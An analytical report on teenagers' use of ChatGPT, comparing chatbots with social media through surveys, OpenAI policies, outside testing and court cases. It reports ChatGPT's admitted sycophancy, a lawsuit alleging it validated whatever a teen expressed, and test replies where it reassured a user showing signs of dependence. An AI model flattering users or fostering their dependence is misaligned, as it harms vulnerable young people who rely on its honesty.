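*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest survey of American teenagers by the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation. Of the 1,458 teens aged 13 to 17 surveyed online between 25 September and 9 October 2025, 64% said they used chatbots. Most of those must have used ChatGPT, since 59% of all the teens named it, according to Scientific American.

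Pew asked the chatbot users, "Have you ever used artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?" Of all teens, 57% (89% of chatbot users) had used them to search for information, 54% (85%) for help with schoolwork, 47% (74%) for fun or entertainment, 16% (25%) for casual conversation and 12% (18%) for emotional support or advice. The margin of error for the full sample is 3.3 points, so information and schoolwork are too close to rank.

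These results support Jonas in that far more teens have used chatbots for schoolwork than for company. But "ever used" has the same weakness as OpenAI's figure, because a teen who tried something once counts as much as one who does it every night. McClain and colleagues also asked how much of their schoolwork teens do with a chatbot's help, and one in ten said all or most of it. That still doesn't show how much of their time with a chatbot goes on schoolwork.

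The second large survey is Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), which the organisation calls its AI Census. It covered 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 between 18 and 26 March 2026. Of these, 67% had used a chatbot, and 40% named ChatGPT as the AI they used most often. The share who use ChatGPT at all is likely to be higher.

Common Sense Media asked children who use AI how often they use it for various purposes. Entertainment came first, at 89%, followed by schoolwork at 85% and making things such as images or stories at 75%. Among teenagers, schoolwork led entertainment by 91% to 84% at ages 13 to 15 and by 94% to 91% at 16 and 17, although the last gap is too small to mean much. The question covered every kind of AI, including image generators and the summaries in Google's search results, so it probably recorded more entertainment use than a question about chatbots would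 have.

The census also recorded how often teens use AI, which allows a rough check on OpenAI's figure. Among 16- and 17-year-olds, 61% use AI at least once a week, and about 55% use it for schoolwork that often, so around nine in ten weekly users do some schoolwork with AI each week. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, the share is about eight in ten. These estimates cover all AI and assume that the teens answered consistently, but they make OpenAI's figure easy to believe, especially because its categories go well beyond schoolwork.

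But the same calculation makes other uses look dominant too. Among all weekly users aged 9 to 17, about eight in ten use AI for fun each week. A company could cite that number just as truthfully to present AI as mainly entertainment.

A question about where children would turn first gives Jonas better support. For help with schoolwork, 23% would ask a chatbot before any person, rising to 38% at 16 and 17. For feelings or personal problems, only 5% would. So teenagers prefer a chatbot to a person much more often for homework than for comfort. Still, none of these surveys measured the share of chats or time spent on each purpose. A later survey, Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), deliberately covers only schoolwork, so it cannot show whether schoolwork or free-time use is more common.

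Looking things up and getting help with schoolwork appear to be the most common uses of chatbots among American teens, measured by the share who have used them for each purpose. It is unknown whether teens use them mainly for schoolwork.

### Have 70% of teens used an AI companion?

People who think chatbots have become teenagers' friends usually cite *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), a Common Sense Media report. It reported that 72% of teens had used AI companions at least once and that 52% used them at least a few times a month. The survey covered 1,060 teens aged 13 to 17 between 30 April and 14 May 2025. About a third of them came from a panel that people can choose to join, which makes it harder to know how well the sample represents teens in general.

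The 72% is so high mainly because the survey defined companions broadly, as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". Its examples were Character.AI and Replika, both built for that purpose, but sites like ChatGPT or Claude could also count if teens used them as companions. The listed activities included chatting about "your day, interests, or anything on your mind". A boy who had once talked to ChatGPT about his favourite game could reasonably have said yes.

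Robb and Mann told respondents to leave out homework helpers and other tools that just answer questions. They acknowledged that some teens may have included ordinary use of ChatGPT anyway, which would inflate the results. One sign of this is that 46% of all teens said they used or saw AI companions as a tool or program.

On a narrower question, a much lower share of teens (33%) said they used companions for social interaction or relationships. Even that figure included 18% who practised conversation and 12% who did role-play. Only 9% had a companion as a friend or best friend, 8% used one for romantic or flirtatious interactions, and 12% used one for emotional or mental health support. Teens could choose several answers, so depending on how much these last three groups overlap, between 12% and 29% used companions for friendship, romance or emotional support.

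People who repeat the number tend to leave out its qualifications. Common Sense Media's press release *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) called the use of companions "mainstream teen behavior". A year later, the Associated Press article *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* (Ortutay, 2026) said that more than 70% of American teens were turning to chatbots for companionship. The survey doesn't support that. Most of the teens who had used a companion did not report using it socially, and 80% of users spent more time with their friends than with the AI.

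But the survey has a more worrying result than the 72%. A third of companion users (33%), or about a quarter of all the teens surveyed, had at some point chosen to discuss something important or serious with an AI companion instead of a real person. Some 17% of users had done this only once or twice, while 4% did it frequently.

### How many teens seek emotional support?

The answer depends heavily on the question.

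| Survey | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues, autumn 2025 | Ever using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% of teens aged 13 to 17 |
| Robb and Mann, spring 2025 | Using AI companions for emotional or mental health support | 12% of teens aged 13 to 17 |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | How often children use AI to discuss feelings or personal problems | 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17 ever do; 13% do so at least weekly |

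The first two surveys used different samples and wording, so their agreement on 12% is reassuring. The census's far higher figure, 37%, may partly reflect its wording, since a teenager can complain to ChatGPT about a teacher without thinking of it as emotional support. The census figure also includes children who answered "less than once a month", who account for 14 of the 37 percentage points. Common Sense Media ran the census later than the other two surveys, so some of the difference may be real growth, but the change in wording makes it impossible to say how much.

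All three figures could also be too low. Robb and Mann warn that teens may underreport behaviour they think others will disapprove of, and here they would have good reason to. Pew recruited teens through their parents, 58% of whom said they would not be OK with their teen getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot.

Use of chatbots for emotional support also varies widely by race and is more common among children who are lonely or unhappy. Pew found that 21% of Black teens had sought emotional support or advice from a chatbot, compared with 13% of Hispanic teens and 8% of White teens. In the census, 45% of AI users who felt lonely at least some of the time had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who rarely or never felt lonely. Among children who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10, 16% turned to a chatbot first with such problems,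 compared with 2% of those who rated it at 9 or 10. Common Sense Media cautions that a single survey can't show whether AI use makes children lonelier or lonely children use more AI.

OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, said in 2025 that "emotional overreliance" on the technology was a "really common thing" with young people, according to Ortutay. He and Jonas could both be right, because a teenager can use ChatGPT mostly for homework and still depend on it when she is upset. So OpenAI can't use the popularity of schoolwork to show that companion use is rare, or that AI avoids the problems of social media. Even by the lowest estimate, about one in eight American teens has gone to a chatbot for emotional support.

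## In what ways is AI unlike social media, and in what ways alike?

"AI is not social media" can mean that chatbots work differently from Instagram or TikTok, or that governments should write different rules for chatbots. Both claims are mostly right. But OpenAI's case for access also requires that the differences leave teenagers no worse off, and some differences make chatbots riskier.

### How OpenAI has used the claim

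An early version of the comparison with social media comes from India. In February 2026, *Don’t regulate AI like social media, says OpenAI’s Pragya Misra* (Bose, 2026) reported remarks by Misra, OpenAI's head of strategy and global affairs in the country. The headline makes the comparison, but the words Bose quoted from Misra were about young people becoming dependent on AI, which she acknowledged was a growing concern. "We may not get it right each time," she said, adding that psychologists and therapists now advise the company on sensitive replies.

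OpenAI contrasts AI with social media most fully in *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots*, published in May 2026. OpenAI wrote that social media was "fundamentally designed to capture attention and maximize engagement", while AI is at its core a tool for building, discovery, education and creativity. It asked European lawmakers to keep "a clear legal distinction" between AI tools and services with different designs, goals and risks.

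OpenAI's comparison is a little unfair, because it describes social media by its business motive and AI by its best uses. Someone could as easily call Instagram a tool for keeping up with friends, and ChatGPT a product whose maker wants people to come back. Later in the document, OpenAI said companies should not build AI systems to encourage emotional overreliance, compulsive engagement or secrecy from parents. Compulsive engagement is the usual complaint about social media, so OpenAI evidently thinks a chatbot could have the same fault.

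In July, according to Semafor's paraphrase, Jonas argued that AI differs from social media because teenagers use it mainly for schoolwork. The blueprint instead based the distinction on what companies design AI for. The surveys of American teenagers only partly support Jonas's argument.

By August, OpenAI was using the claim in its lobbying. OpenAI (2026) backed SB 1119, a bill on children's safety with companion chatbots, in a letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, on 28 August. The company wrote that the bill "appropriately recognizes that AI is not social media" and contrasted it with laws aimed at addictive feeds. O'Leary (2026) repeated the line three days later in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*.

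OpenAI used the claim here to support regulation, including independent audits, so the claim was not just a way of avoiding rules. OpenAI also used it to protect memory, a feature it cares about, which lets ChatGPT carry information from one conversation to the next. Both the letter and O'Leary's post praised lawmakers for preserving responsible uses of memory. Legislators amended the bill on the day of the letter, and one change narrowed the situations in which families could sue AI companies, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*. Gizmodo could not establish whether Altman had any part in the amendments, and a person familiar with the matter denied that he and Newsom had spoken directly that week.

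### Feeds and Sora

A social media feed ranks posts by how likely they are to hold a user's attention, and there is always another post. An ordinary ChatGPT conversation has no such feed, so a teenager has to think of something to say next, which gives her a chance to stop.

OpenAI has experimented with feeds, however. In autumn 2025 it launched Sora, an app for sharing short AI-generated videos, which AP (2026) described as the company's "social media app". Sora went viral and raised alarm in Hollywood and elsewhere, and in March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the app. The app and website shut on 26 April, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, which set 24 September as the closing date for the version outside developers could build on.

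When Misra spoke in February, OpenAI was running a social media app, Sora, and it published the European blueprint only weeks after closing the app. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*, a summary for parents, still lists Sora's rules for teenagers. Infinite scroll was off by default, the app did not recommend teen accounts to adults, and adults could not start private messages with teens. These are sensible precautions of the kind a social media company would take.

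Sora also shows the problem with a legal line between AI and social media, because it was both. Meta, too, owns Instagram and offers a chatbot. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by regulating features instead of types of company. Rules on feeds would apply to any service with an endless feed, and rules on chatbots would apply to any service that talks like a person. OpenAI would still get much of what it wants, since a limit on infinite scroll would not affect a normal ChatGPT conversation. But rules on advertising to children or using their data would apply to both ChatGPT and Instagram.

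ChatGPT may also become more like a feed. According to *Friend or Tool?* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, OpenAI was preparing in October 2025 to roll out Pulse, which delivers personalised updates based on a user's chats, feedback and connected apps. A short daily update is much less absorbing than TikTok, but like a feed, it arrives without the user having to ask for it.

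### Peers, comparison and strangers

On Instagram, a teenager posts in front of her classmates and can count how many of them liked the post. A private ChatGPT conversation has no audience, followers or likes. If she writes something foolish there, nobody at school will pass around a screenshot unless she shares it.

ChatGPT involves less social comparison than social media because it does not show a teenager a stream of her friends' best photographs. She can still upload a picture of herself and ask how attractive she is, or ask for a diet. OpenAI said in its European blueprint that AI systems should not reinforce harmful body ideals through appearance ratings or restrictive diet coaching for under-18s. Linked accounts also have a setting, on by default, that reduces content about extreme beauty ideals.

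ChatGPT's clearest advantage over social media is probably that an adult looking for children to message cannot reach them through a private chat with a machine. Group chats would weaken this advantage, and it is unclear whether teen accounts have them now. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens* listed group chats among the features that parents could manage, but OpenAI's current list of parental settings does not include them.

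### Notifications and time spent

Many social media notifications are about other people, such as a new comment or a friend's post. ChatGPT has fewer reasons to interrupt a teenager because nobody else is taking part. In its July and August announcements, OpenAI promises reminders to take a break but sets no limit on messages inviting teenagers back to the app. The parental settings have no switch for these messages either. Parents can set Quiet Hours, but none are scheduled by default.

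It is hard to tell whether OpenAI wants teenagers to spend more time in ChatGPT, but it has less reason than Instagram to keep a 15-year-old online on a given evening. A company that depends on advertising earns more the longer people scroll. OpenAI shows ads to adults on its free tier and its Go subscription, but says it does not currently show them to teens. A long conversation on a free teen account therefore brings in no advertising money, and OpenAI has to pay for the computing power it uses.

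When a teenager turns 18, she leaves the teen experience, and OpenAI can then show her ads or sell her a subscription. This gives OpenAI a stronger reason to make her a regular user who still turns to ChatGPT in five years than to keep her chatting for three hours tonight.

The NYU centre argued that friendliness drives engagement and revenue for chatbots, just as it does on social media. It gave no revenue figures, but it described what happened when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users found the new model's tone muted, even emotionless, and objected so strongly that OpenAI partially restored the previous model within 24 hours. The episode shows that many customers wanted a warmer chatbot and that OpenAI was quick to give it back to them. That demand is awkward for a company trying to make a chatbot less like a friend, though the episode doesn't show that OpenAI designs ChatGPT to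 maximise time spent.

### Advertising and data

OpenAI says it does not show ads to teens, and testing so far supports this. Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, found no ads on free accounts registered to 13-year-olds. They did see frequent product recommendations with photos, prices and links to buy. These are not ads if nobody paid for them, but a 13-year-old may not notice the difference.

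The Institute found OpenAI's promise not to show ads to teenagers in its help articles but not in its privacy policy or legal terms, and OpenAI's summary for parents says only that ads are not "currently" shown. The promise also doesn't protect a teenager whose account lists her as an adult, because she can be shown ads like any adult user.

On every teen account the testers created, the settings for personalised ads, personalised marketing and marketing measurement were on by default. The advertising settings disappeared when the testers upgraded to a paid account. The personalised ads setting does little while an account has no ads, but OpenAI says most other settings do not change automatically when a teen account becomes an adult one. A teenager who never changed the advertising setting could therefore turn 18 with personalised ads already on. The Institute said a new California law will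 require these settings to be off for teenagers in that state.

Personalised ads in ChatGPT can use the text of chats, ChatGPT's replies, saved memories and location. A girl may have told ChatGPT when she became unhappy with her weight and what her mother said about it, whereas Instagram can guess that she is unhappy from what she watches. OpenAI says it does not share data directly with advertisers, but the Institute pointed out that a company can build profiles of its users, keep them to itself and charge advertisers to reach the right people.

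The Institute found that OpenAI can also train its models on teenagers' chats unless the teenager or a parent opts out, and that the company treats teen and adult data alike for this purpose. A request to delete data affects only future training. For linked accounts, OpenAI's help pages listed the setting that allows training as off by default at the start of August, but as on by the end of November. Parents who read the earlier page may believe that their child's chats are excluded, and may want to check the setting.

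### Memory

ChatGPT's memory is also on by default on linked accounts in most places, and parents can turn it off. Social media companies remember what users do too, but mostly to choose what to show next, whereas ChatGPT's memory changes how it talks to the user.

OpenAI defends memory mainly on grounds of safety. Its letter to Newsom called memory "integral" to its teen experience because it helps ChatGPT apply safeguards consistently and notice worrying patterns. O'Leary added that it lets teenagers continue long projects without starting again. The safety argument is plausible, since a model that remembers a boy mentioning self-harm on Monday can give a much better answer when he asks about painkillers on Thursday. But the same memory lets ChatGPT bring up his dog's name and his argument with his father, as a friend would. Neither the letter nor the post cites evidence on whether memory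 makes teenagers safer on balance. OpenAI could test this by comparing replies to the same risky messages with memory on and off.

### Private talk and agreement

Some of ChatGPT's risks come from the same features that make it safer than a social media feed. A teenager can ask it about puberty or coming out without being mocked, because there is no audience. But the lack of an audience also means that no friend will read what she wrote and ask whether she is all right. A classmate who saw her post something dark on Instagram might tell a teacher, while her parents may never find out if she writes it to ChatGPT.

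The chatbot in this private conversation also tends to agree with the teenager. AI researchers call this sycophancy, and OpenAI admitted in April 2025 that it had made ChatGPT's personality too sycophantic. Three months later, a paper from the Oxford Internet Institute reported that training language models to be warmer made them less reliable, according to the NYU centre. If the finding holds for current models, a company that makes a chatbot friendlier for teenagers cannot expect its advice to stay as reliable.

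Like a chatbot, a social media feed can reinforce a teenager's opinions, by surrounding her with people who share them. But only the chatbot can respond to her own words, for example by agreeing with her excuse for not eating lunch. Adam Raine's family made this kind of agreement central to their lawsuit, alleging that ChatGPT was working as designed "to continually encourage and validate whatever Adam expressed". OpenAI disputes their account of his death.

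This can also help a teenager. A chatbot can disagree with the excuse, suggest that she talk to her mother and give her a helpline number within seconds. A feed can show a link to a helpline, but it cannot discuss with her why she does not want to call. OpenAI also decides how its model should respond, whereas a social media company has to deal with whatever its users post. In principle, this makes a chatbot's faults easier to fix.

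### Does ChatGPT still talk like a friend?

OpenAI has written rules to stop ChatGPT from acting as a teenager's friend or partner. They are in the Under-18 Model Spec, the part of its published rules for model behaviour that applies to users under 18. OpenAI announced this part in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (December 2025). When it launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, OpenAI said that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teens, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness.

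Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, said that for this change her team looked for cues "that might make a teenager kind of develop a relationship to it", according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens with stronger safety protections* (2026). This is a good approach because a teenager can become attached to a chatbot that never says anything romantic.

The Youth AI Safety Institute found little change in practice when it put 168 prompts to accounts registered to 13- and 17-year-olds before and after the August launch. Most of the replies were functionally identical, and several were almost word for word the same. ChatGPT answered "Probably deep blue" when asked for its favourite colour. When asked whether it could talk all night, it agreed both times and added a note about sleep. When a tester wrote that friends were worried about how much they talked to ChatGPT,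 it accepted the concern but replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

Not all of these replies are equally bad. Naming a favourite colour is fairly harmless, although it implies a preference that the model is not supposed to claim. The Institute also objected to phrases such as "I understand" and "I'm glad you told me". But a teenager who has just admitted something painful may need to hear something like this, and a chatbot that avoided all such phrases would seem cold. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* similarly argues that a flat "no" to a flirtatious message can leave a teenager feeling shut out, while a gentle deflection can keep their trust. It also argues that developers should test a chatbot's intimacy as a safety risk in its own right.

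The reply about not having to stop is more serious because it reassured a tester who had described a possible sign of dependence. The Institute found this to be part of a pattern. ChatGPT reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when the danger came from another person, such as a stranger online or an aggressive brother, but rarely did so when the possible problem was the teenager's attachment to ChatGPT.

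The testers wrote these prompts to draw out friend-like behaviour, so the results do not measure how often it appears when teenagers ask for help with schoolwork. But the teenagers most at risk are those who write messages like these, and the August rules seem to have changed very little for them.

### What do studies of emotional dependence show?

Two linked studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, published in March 2025, are among the most useful evidence on dependence. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that people who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. They also socialised less and showed more problematic use, according to the abstract quoted in MIT Media Lab's *ChatGPT might be making its most frequent users more lonely*. The pattern held for text and voice, and for every type of conversation the researchers studied.

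One study was an experiment in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. This allows a fair comparison of voice with text. But the researchers did not assign how long people used ChatGPT, so the experiment can't show that heavy use makes people lonely; lonely people may have chosen to use it more. In the other study, researchers analysed more than three million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. They found that a small group of users accounted for a large share of the most emotional conversations.

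The experiment included no minors, so applying its results to a 14-year-old takes some guesswork. Teenagers might be more vulnerable, since they are still learning how friendships work. They might be less vulnerable if school keeps them around other people for much of the day. Common Sense Media's census of children found a similar link, and it leaves the same doubt about cause and effect.

In July 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman called young people's dependence on AI "bad and dangerous", according to Storyboard18's *Sam Altman sounds alarm over AI dependence among teens* (2025). OpenAI is unusually well placed to study this dependence because it introduced the features of ChatGPT for Teens to accounts gradually. If it chose the early accounts at random, it could check whether teenagers who got the features first used ChatGPT less late at night, or had fewer emotional conversations with it, than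 those still waiting.

### Different risks or smaller risks?

Several critics compared chatbots with social media well before the July post, mostly in response to the parental controls that OpenAI introduced in September 2025. Quartz's *ChatGPT has come to its YouTube moment* likened OpenAI's plans for a teen version to YouTube Kids, which launched in 2015, after YouTube was already a regular part of children's lives. In Fortune (2025), a former employee of Twitter and Meta wrote that AI companies were moving fast and leaving regulation until too late, as social media companies had. When the teen version arrived in August 2026, WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot* compared its automatic restrictions to Meta's teen accounts on Instagram.

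These comparisons are about how companies behave, so pointing out that ChatGPT has no feed does not answer them. A company can release any kind of product to children before it understands the effects.

Other writers think the comparison makes chatbots look too safe. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* predicted in 2025 that chatbots would become even more engaging than social media feeds, because they adapt to each user, speak in realistic voices and nearly always affirm what the user says. Quartz also thought chatbots posed problems beyond YouTube's, because they "form relationships with children" as well as showing them content. These writers agree with OpenAI that AI is not social media but draw the opposite conclusion.

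The difference also matters for responsibility. When a stranger posts something cruel on Instagram, Meta can say that it did not write the post, but OpenAI's model writes ChatGPT's replies, and OpenAI shapes how it writes them. The NYU centre argued that this control undermines any attempt by AI companies to present themselves as merely passing on what other people say. The same control makes a chatbot easier to fix, so OpenAI can hardly take credit for that control without accepting more of the blame when a reply does harm.

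These similarities and differences do not establish which product is more dangerous overall, because one serious risk can outweigh several minor ones. A fair comparison would measure the same outcomes, such as sleep, loneliness and self-harm, in similar teenagers who spend similar amounts of time on each product. OpenAI cited no such comparison in the blueprint, the July post or the letter to Newsom.

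The answer probably also depends on the teenager. A girl whose classmates bully her online is likely safer spending the evening with ChatGPT than on Instagram, because they cannot reach her there. For a boy who has stopped talking to his family, ChatGPT could easily be worse, because it is always available and nobody who knows him will notice how much he is telling it.

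## Which mistakes of social media does OpenAI say it is avoiding, and has it avoided them?

OpenAI has named two mistakes that social media companies made: considering their effects on children too late and targeting children with advertising. OpenAI was also late to consider ChatGPT's effects on children, but testers have found no ads on ChatGPT's teen accounts. Critics also want OpenAI to make safety the default, publish evidence that its protections work, and accept outside accountability. OpenAI now recommends all three, but its own record on them is mixed.

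### What OpenAI has said

Jonas spoke of "the mistakes that were made before us" but did not name any, and neither did O'Leary in her August post. The clearest statement of one is in OpenAI's Teen Safety Blueprint, a November 2025 policy document, which argues that people did not consider social media's effects on children until long after it was widely adopted.

Fidji Simo, who ran the Facebook app before becoming OpenAI's CEO of Applications, made a similar point that month. She told Wired that Meta had failed at "actually anticipating the risks that our products would create in society" (Paoli, 2025, *OpenAI's Fidji Simo says Meta's team didn't anticipate risks of AI products*).

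At an event in Paris in June 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called "no targeted advertising on kids" a "big lesson from the social media age", according to the transcript in OpenAI's *Youth Wellbeing in the Age of AI* (2026). In another session that day, Bruce Reed of Common Sense Media said he thought the larger lesson was to avoid making a platform as sticky as possible for young people, whatever the business model. OpenAI linked avoiding past mistakes to "safety by design", which includes age checks and parental controls, in its summary of Reed's session, *A Conversation with Common Sense Media's Bruce Reed about Youth Safety* (2026).

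OpenAI has not called published evidence or outside accountability lessons from social media. That connection is an inference from its policies and its critics' statements.

### Did OpenAI protect teenagers in time?

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the main protections for teenagers followed about three years later.

| Date | Protection | Time since release |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Parental controls | 2 years 10 months |
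| December 2025 | Under-18 Model Spec | 3 years 1 month |
| January 2026 | Age prediction | 3 years 2 months |
| August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens and the first published under-18 evaluations | 3 years 9 months |

About a quarter of American teens were using ChatGPT for schoolwork at the start of 2025, according to a Pew finding cited in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. OpenAI did not introduce parental controls until September, and by November ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users of all ages. By the standard of its own Blueprint, OpenAI made the same mistake as the social media companies.

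OpenAI acted faster to protect teenagers than social media companies did. YouTube launched in 2005 and released YouTube Kids ten years later. But ChatGPT also spread faster, so a shorter delay could still leave many teenagers without protection.

The timing also suggests OpenAI was responding to pressure. It announced its plan for parental controls on 26 August 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued. A report in The Verge, republished by the campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2025), said the company's first statement about his death had offered condolences but little about what it would do. Simo said mental health was one of her first initiatives when she joined that August, so the lawsuit may not have been the only reason for the plan.

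Simo described OpenAI's path as "uncharted" and said that new features brought new safety challenges every week. But Mathilde Cerioli, chief scientist at OpenAI's partner everyone.AI, told the Paris event that teenagers' emotional reliance on AI "was really foreseeable". She said that experts she spoke to about two and a half years earlier had repeatedly raised it. They had no good data on children and AI, but they knew enough about how adolescents form attachments. If she is right, OpenAI could have had this warning around the end of 2023, well before Adam started using ChatGPT.

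Jonas has given a different reason for building a teen version. She argued that teenagers without a safe space of their own will turn to a less safe AI model, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The argument is reasonable in 2026, when teenagers have many chatbots to choose from, but it does not explain the delay, because in 2022 and 2023 the less safe option was often ChatGPT itself.

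OpenAI did better with a later product, where it seems to have put teen safety ahead of another goal. It had planned to let ChatGPT write erotica for adults but held back, partly because its age-estimation system was failing to identify too many teenagers, according to Robbie Torney, head of AI and digital assessments at Common Sense Media, who cited press reports from the time.

People inside OpenAI may have disagreed about the decision. Demand Progress' *AI Companies Dismiss Safety Warnings in Pursuit of Profits* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive after she warned that this "adult mode" would harm users. The timing does not prove that she was fired because of the warning.

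### Is safety the default?

Many of the safety tools that social media companies have built for children are of little use. The Cybersafety Research Center tested 86 of them on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, checking whether each one worked as described and whether a child could realistically find and use it. Only 35 passed both tests, Clare Duffy reported for CNN in *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working*. The other 51 were "broken, buried, or missing", according to NYU's *Many Child Safety Features on Social Apps Don't Work, Report Finds*.

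Northeastern University reports that Instagram failed on 20 of 29 features, Snapchat on 8 of 11 and YouTube on 10 of 22, which leaves 13 failures out of 24 for TikTok. In one test, TikTok began suggesting searches for material on self-harm and disordered eating to an account registered to a minor, although it was supposed to block those searches. The companies largely disputed the findings. The 51 failures include tools that worked but were too hard to find.

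Another problem with tools that parents have to switch on is that most parents don't use them. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and the paediatrician Jenny Radesky wrote that parental controls don't help most families "because people don't understand or adopt them". Josh Golin, who runs Fairplay, a non-profit that campaigns against marketing to children, told Engadget that the overwhelming majority of parents do not use such tools, partly because companies deliberately make them hard to find. None of the three gave a percentage.

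Even so, the largest platforms (Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat) have moved away from protective defaults and back towards parental controls, according to LSE's *More work needed for regulation to drive systemic change*.

Ahead of the G7 summit in June 2026, OpenAI wrote that responsibility for safety "should not fall primarily on parents or young people themselves" (OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership*). Jonas told Axios that AI tools "need to be by default safe", and O'Leary wrote that users cannot turn off the protections in ChatGPT for Teens. The stricter content rules do apply to every teen account, so OpenAI has avoided much of this mistake.

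But several protections still depend on a parent. When OpenAI announced plans for a teen version in September 2025, Golin objected that the company was "still relying on parents to manage teens' experiences" (Fairplay (2025)). His objection still applies to parental alerts and Quiet Hours. According to *Tech Justice Law demands transparency as OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens* (So (2026)), limits on long-term memory also required parental controls when ChatGPT for Teens launched, which Golin's colleague Brendan Bouffard called "a major gap in safety".

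OpenAI told Engadget that it currently sends alerts only to parents with linked accounts. It may have no way to reach other parents, but its terms require a parent's consent for users aged 13 to 17, so it could ask for a parent's email address when a teenager signs up. Some teenagers would enter a friend's address, but many parents who would never look for the controls would hear about them.

Meta will soon have stricter default time limits for teenagers than OpenAI. A settlement reached in August 2026 will generally limit teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and block access between midnight and 6 a.m., according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The California Attorney General said only a parent can lift these limits.

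A two-hour limit would make less sense for ChatGPT than for social media, since a student might need ChatGPT for longer the night before an exam. An overnight block is easier to defend, and OpenAI could keep crisis help available during it so that a teenager in distress at 3 a.m. could still get a helpline number.

### Has OpenAI published evidence that its protections work?

*Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (2025) examines 352 press releases and blog posts that YouTube, TikTok, Meta and Snapchat published between 2019 and 2024. The Cybersafety Research Center's results show that such announcements prove little, and the same caution should apply to OpenAI's.

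In August 2026, OpenAI added under-18 evaluations to its system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. These evaluations test how a model handles difficult cases involving self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content. They should help outsiders see whether a new model handles such cases worse than the last one.

These tests don't measure the rest of the system, however. A model could pass every test written for 14-year-olds and still fail to protect one whom OpenAI has classified as an adult. Torney told Engadget that OpenAI had not published how often age prediction mistakes teenagers for adults or adults for teenagers. He and Radesky also wanted to know how many families have linked accounts, how long alerts take to arrive and how often OpenAI fails to send one when it should.

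Jonas told Engadget that full-time employees review all flagged content before OpenAI notifies a parent, and that the company aims to do so within an hour. Golin doubted that OpenAI had enough staff for a thorough review, and asked how many chats it flags each day, how many people review them and how long they spend on each. OpenAI must have at least some of these figures, because otherwise it could not know whether it was meeting its one-hour target.

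OpenAI does sometimes publish uncomfortable information. Paoli described an audit the company released in October 2025, which found that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal intent each week. OpenAI also took part in the MIT research that linked heavy use to loneliness. But it has said much less about how often its protections fail.

The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called on AI companies to show regularly that their teen safety systems work in languages other than English, because social media companies had failed users who did not speak English, often with tragic results. Discussing alerts, Torney said that teenagers in the Netherlands or Singapore express distress differently from Americans.

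Much of the existing outside testing comes from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, which receives funding from the OpenAI Foundation. The Institute has sharply criticised ChatGPT for Teens, so the money does not appear to have bought favourable results. Still, families would have more reason to trust the testing if some of it came from groups with no financial tie to OpenAI. Meetali Jain, who runs Tech Justice Law, said that while companies police themselves, "we will never be able to hold them to their word". She wants OpenAI to commit to independent third-party tests.

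### What have the courts decided about social media?

American juries first held social media companies liable for harm to minors in two cases in March 2026. In one, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in the case of Kaley, a young woman who had used social media compulsively as a small child and suffered from depression and anxiety. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70%, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026).

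The day before, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from child predators (Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026)). In August, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $567 million to address harm to young people (ABC 10 News San Diego's *Court orders Meta to pay $567 million to address kids' mental health* (2026)). Another New Mexico penalty, of $25 billion, is not counted here because it concerned privacy and hate speech.

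The Los Angeles verdict is not final. Meta appealed (BNN Bloomberg's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)) after the judge refused to overturn it (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). There has been no second verdict in the Los Angeles cases. Meta settled with two more teenagers around the start of their trial in October (Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026)), and Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled soon afterwards (CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*). Thousands of other lawsuits are pending.

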